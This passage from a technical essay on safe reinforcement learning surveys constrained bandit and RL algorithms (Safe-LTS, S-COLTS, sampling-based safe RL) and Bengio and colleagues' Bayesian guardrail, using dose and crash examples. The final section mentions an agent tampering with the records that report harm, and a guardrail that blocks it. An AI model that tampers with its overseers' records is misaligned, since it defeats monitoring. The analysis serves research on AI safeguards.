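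Suppose a doctor can set a drug's dose anywhere from 0 to 1. The average side effect is μ times the dose and must not exceed 0.3. The true μ is 0.5, so the largest safe dose is 0.6. If the doctor knows only that μ is at most 1, she can safely give up to 0.3. Once her measurements narrow μ to between 0.4 and 0.6, she can give up to 0.5, and a range of 0.49 to 0.51 allows a dose of about 0.59.

Their algorithm, Safe-LTS, samples θ at random, as Thompson sampling does, but does not sample μ. It allows only actions that meet the constraint for every value of μ in a confidence region, and takes the one that looks best under the sampled θ. An overly optimistic sample can therefore make the agent overrate a dose without making it exceed the limit. All rounds are safe as long as the region contains the true μ throughout, which it does with high probability.

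The doctor can always start with a dose of zero, which has no side effect in this model. Instead of a mentor, she relies on this known safe dose and on the assumption that side effects are proportional to the dose, which lets her learn about large doses from small ones. If the side effect jumped at a dose of 0.55, measurements at 0.5 would not reveal the jump, and the guarantee would not apply.

Safe-LTS has regret of the order of d^(3/2)√T, up to logarithmic factors, the same as linear Thompson sampling without a constraint. The constants are worse. At first the best action may lie outside the allowed set, so the agent needs stronger random variation in θ to keep exploring towards it. The variation has to be larger by a factor of

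1 + 2LS/C,

where L and S are upper limits on the size of an action and of the unknown parameters. If both are 1 and C is 0.3, the factor is about 7.7, and it also multiplies the main term of the regret bound. In simulations with four-dimensional actions and 10,000 rounds, averaged over 20 problems, regret grew at about the same rate as for an agent that knew the safe set from the start.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) presents a related algorithm that requires the expected reward in every round to stay above a limit set by a known baseline action. Over T rounds, it falls back on the baseline at most about log T times, but its regret grows roughly with √T.

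### The price of always being safe

*Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) randomly perturbs both the estimated reward and the estimated constraints. The same random vector raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated constraint values, so a draw that makes the best action look good also tends to make it look permissible. If each constraint had a separate draw, every additional constraint would add another chance of mistakenly ruling out the best action.

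The action chosen this way may be unsafe, so the first variant, S-COLTS, moves it towards a known safe action until it meets the constraint for every parameter value in the confidence region. In the drug example, suppose the doctor's range for μ is 0.4 to 0.6 and the draw is 0.45. This draw gives a dose of 0.67, which S-COLTS reduces to 0.5. S-COLTS takes less computation than Safe-LTS, whose more complex constraints can make the optimization ten times slower.

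S-COLTS has no violations with high probability. Its regret is of the order of √(d³T) multiplied by

1 + Δ/Γ,

where Δ is the reward lost by taking the known safe action instead of the best one, and Γ is the distance between the safe action's cost and the limit. If Δ is 0.5, a margin of 0.25 gives a factor of 3, and a margin of 0.05 gives a factor of 11. The agent also has to repeat the safe action on the order of 1/Γ² times at the start to measure the margin. An action that is only just safe is therefore a poor starting point. Gangrade and Saligrama note that a factor of this kind appears in all known bounds for such methods, and describe it as the price of always being safe.

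They also cite a lower bound showing that, in these problems, either the regret or the total violation must grow at least as fast as √T. An agent that never violates the constraint therefore cannot have logarithmic regret. In the drug example, this is because the best dose lies exactly at the limit, and after t measurements the doctor knows the limit only to within about 1/√t. She can stay that far below it and lose reward, or aim for it and sometimes exceed it. Over a million rounds, errors of 1/√t add up to about 2,000.

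Without a known safe action, no algorithm can guarantee zero violations, since even its first action might be unsafe. Gangrade and Saligrama therefore offer two other variants whose total violation grows roughly as √T. Their bound does not let cautious rounds cancel violations, as PSConRL's does. One of the variants, R-COLTS, draws about log T models in each round and follows the one that predicts the highest reward. This keeps regret low but makes the agent act on the most optimistic draw.

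### Keeping the chance of failure below p

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problems with Entropy Regularization* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) requires that, in every episode, the probability of entering an unsafe state before reaching a goal state be at most p. Each episode ends when the agent reaches a goal state.

Their algorithm keeps a confidence range for each transition probability instead of sampling from a posterior. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of danger. To estimate a policy's risk, it takes the observed frequency of entering unsafe states and adds three times the possible estimation error for each step. If no policy has an estimated risk below p, the agent follows a known baseline policy for the episode. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policies it uses are safe.

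In place of a mentor, this approach relies on the designer knowing at least one fairly safe action for every state from which the agent might enter an unsafe one, or for every state if the designer can't tell which ones those are. Each time the agent takes such an action, the probability that it leads to an unsafe state must be at most p/T_max, where T_max is the maximum episode length. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) similarly assumes a known policy that is strictly within the limit, because otherwise the first policy the agent tried might violate the constraint.

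Mazumdar and colleagues test the method on an example with five states and p = 0.5. The best permitted policy earns about 0.40 per episode and uses the whole allowance, entering the unsafe state in half of all episodes. The baseline policy has a risk of about 10% but earns only about 0.23. The agent keeps to the baseline until it has enough data. With δ = 1% and the published formula for estimation errors, an agent planning for 100,000 episodes has to follow the baseline for more than 10,000 of them.

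Once learning is under way, regret grows with the square root of the number of episodes. The basic algorithm's regret bound also contains the factor 1/(p − p_s), where p_s is the baseline's risk. This factor is about 2.5 in the example but would be 100 for a baseline with a risk of 49%. A second version favours policies that spread their visits over more actions. Its regret bound lacks that factor, and its results varied less between episodes in the simulation.

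The limit applies to each episode separately. To keep the total risk below 1% over 1,000 episodes, the designer would have to set p to one in 100,000. If an episode can last 100 steps, each known safe action can then have at most a one in 10 million chance of failing each time it is used.

The theory also assumes that the agent can still reach a goal from every unsafe state, whatever fixed policy it follows. Mazumdar and colleagues have in mind a robot that briefly enters a forbidden area, or a medical complication that doctors can reverse. A permanent trap violates this assumption. In their earlier work, an episode ended as soon as the agent entered an unsafe state. That setup fits a fatal crash better, but someone still has to supply a working agent for the next episode.

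### Safety in every sampled model

In the earlier trap example, Thompson sampling had a one in 1,000 chance in each epoch of drawing the rival model and taking the fatal action *b*. If it drew two models and took *b* only when *b* was safe under both, this chance would fall to one in a million. With ten draws, it would be 10^−30.

The advantage depends on how likely the agent is to draw a model that contains the danger. If the prior gives such a model a probability of 10%, there is a 35% chance that ten draws all miss it, and the agent needs 44 draws to reduce that chance to 1%.

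Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into an algorithm for robots and other systems with continuous states. It represents the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process and works in episodes:

1. Before training, draw M models from the prior.
2. Before each episode, adjust every model so that its predictions stay within the range that the data so far allow.
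3. Consider only policies whose expected cost is below the limit, by a small margin, in all M models. Among those that would also yield enough new information, choose the one with the highest expected reward under the average model.
4. Run the policy and update the data. Stop when no safe policy would yield enough new information, and keep the safe policy with the highest expected reward.

The agent draws the models only once. If it drew a new set before every episode, each set would be another chance to miss the danger, so the agent would need more draws to keep the total risk of a miss low.

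The safety proof needs at least one of the M models to be within a small distance ζ of the truth everywhere. For this to happen with probability at least 1 − δ, M must be at least

log δ / log(1 − exp(−d(B²/2 + φ(ζ)))),

where d is the number of state variables and B limits how far the truth can differ from the prior's average prediction. The function φ(ζ) measures how rarely a random draw comes that close, and it rises as ζ gets smaller. With B = 1, φ(ζ) = 3 and δ = 5%, the formula requires about 3,300 models for two state variables and 3.6 million for four.

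The required distance can also be tiny, because small errors in a model add up over an episode. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each with a cost of at most 1, and the state has four variables with random noise of standard deviation 0.1. If the starting policy's expected cost is 10 units below the limit, ζ must be less than 0.00005. Vignola and colleagues call their formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice, but their proof does not cover an agent that uses fewer than the formula requires.

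In place of a mentor, the agent has a prior that is accurate to within a known error and at least one policy that is safe in every model the prior allows. The designer might get these from a simulator or from recorded data.

The agent may miss some good policies. Its final policy is only guaranteed to be close to the best one it can reach from a safe starting policy through gradual changes that keep every intermediate policy safe. Suppose a car's starting policy passes an obstacle on the left. Any gradual change to passing on the right includes a policy that drives into the obstacle, so the car may never find the route on the right, even if it is much faster.

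The constraint limits the expected cost of an episode, so individual episodes can still exceed the limit. With a limit of 1, the agent may accept a 1% chance of a crash with a cost of 100.

Vignola and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, and swinging up a pole on a cart and then balancing it. Across five training runs per task, the method met the constraint at every stage and came close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the constraint only in the average model violated it in both tasks. On the pendulum task, the full method also learned faster than ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that spends its first few episodes only exploring.

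They then used a remote-controlled race car that had to drive round a pile of tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. Each observation had 45 numbers, so they replaced the Gaussian process with a set of neural networks, which they trained on recorded drives before letting the car learn online. The safety limit applied to the kinetic energy lost in collisions. In three runs, the car improved on its starting policy while staying within that limit. When it used only the networks' average estimate, it lost more energy in collisions during training.

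These tests support using several models instead of their average, but they provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if none of five runs violates the constraint, the true share of runs that violate it could be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. The method also needs someone to reset the system after each episode.

### The most cautious plausible theory

A designer can also use the posterior to block dangerous actions without changing how the agent chooses actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that rejects any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. The estimate comes from a posterior over theories, each of which predicts the agent's observations and the chance of harm.

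The obvious way to estimate an action's risk is to average the risk each theory predicts, weighted by the theory's posterior probability. Suppose a theory with 1% probability predicts that an action is certainly fatal, and a theory with the other 99% predicts that it is harmless. The average risk is 1%, so a guardrail with a 5% threshold allows the action, even though it is fatal if the first theory is true.

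Bengio and colleagues instead use the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory. They rank theories by posterior probability and count a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always remains plausible, so the highest estimate is never below the true risk. The proof relies on the posterior probability of the true theory rarely falling far below its prior, which Liu and Li's analysis of prior sensitivity also uses.

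In the example, the fatal theory has a prior of 1%, so with δ = 5% the designer would set α just below 0.0005. The theory is then on the list, and the guardrail blocks the action.

This approach relies on a lower limit on the prior probability of the true theory instead of a mentor. A single plausible theory that predicts an action would be fatal can cause the guardrail to block it, even if the theory is false. If the agent's other actions produce no evidence against the false theory, the guardrail blocks the action forever.

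Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a bandit that can explode. It has ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and the agent doesn't know which features bring reward. This gives 1,024 theories with equal prior probability. An episode lasts at most 25 steps, but the bandit explodes and ends the episode immediately if a reward exceeds a certain level, so pursuing high rewards is dangerous. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail.

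With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The theorem applies with δ = 5% only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, and with α that small the agent does almost nothing.

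Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent deaths when its threshold was 10%. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps is about 93%. The theorem makes the risk estimate for each action reliable, but the designer still has to choose a threshold low enough to keep the risk acceptable over the whole run.

The theorem also requires the true theory to describe harm correctly, and a correct description is hard to learn from data. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, both remain on the list until the agent tampers with the records, at which point the new data favour the second theory. If the first theory counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can block the agent's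 first attempt.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit excessive caution. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, giving the agent evidence against theories that wrongly forbid it.
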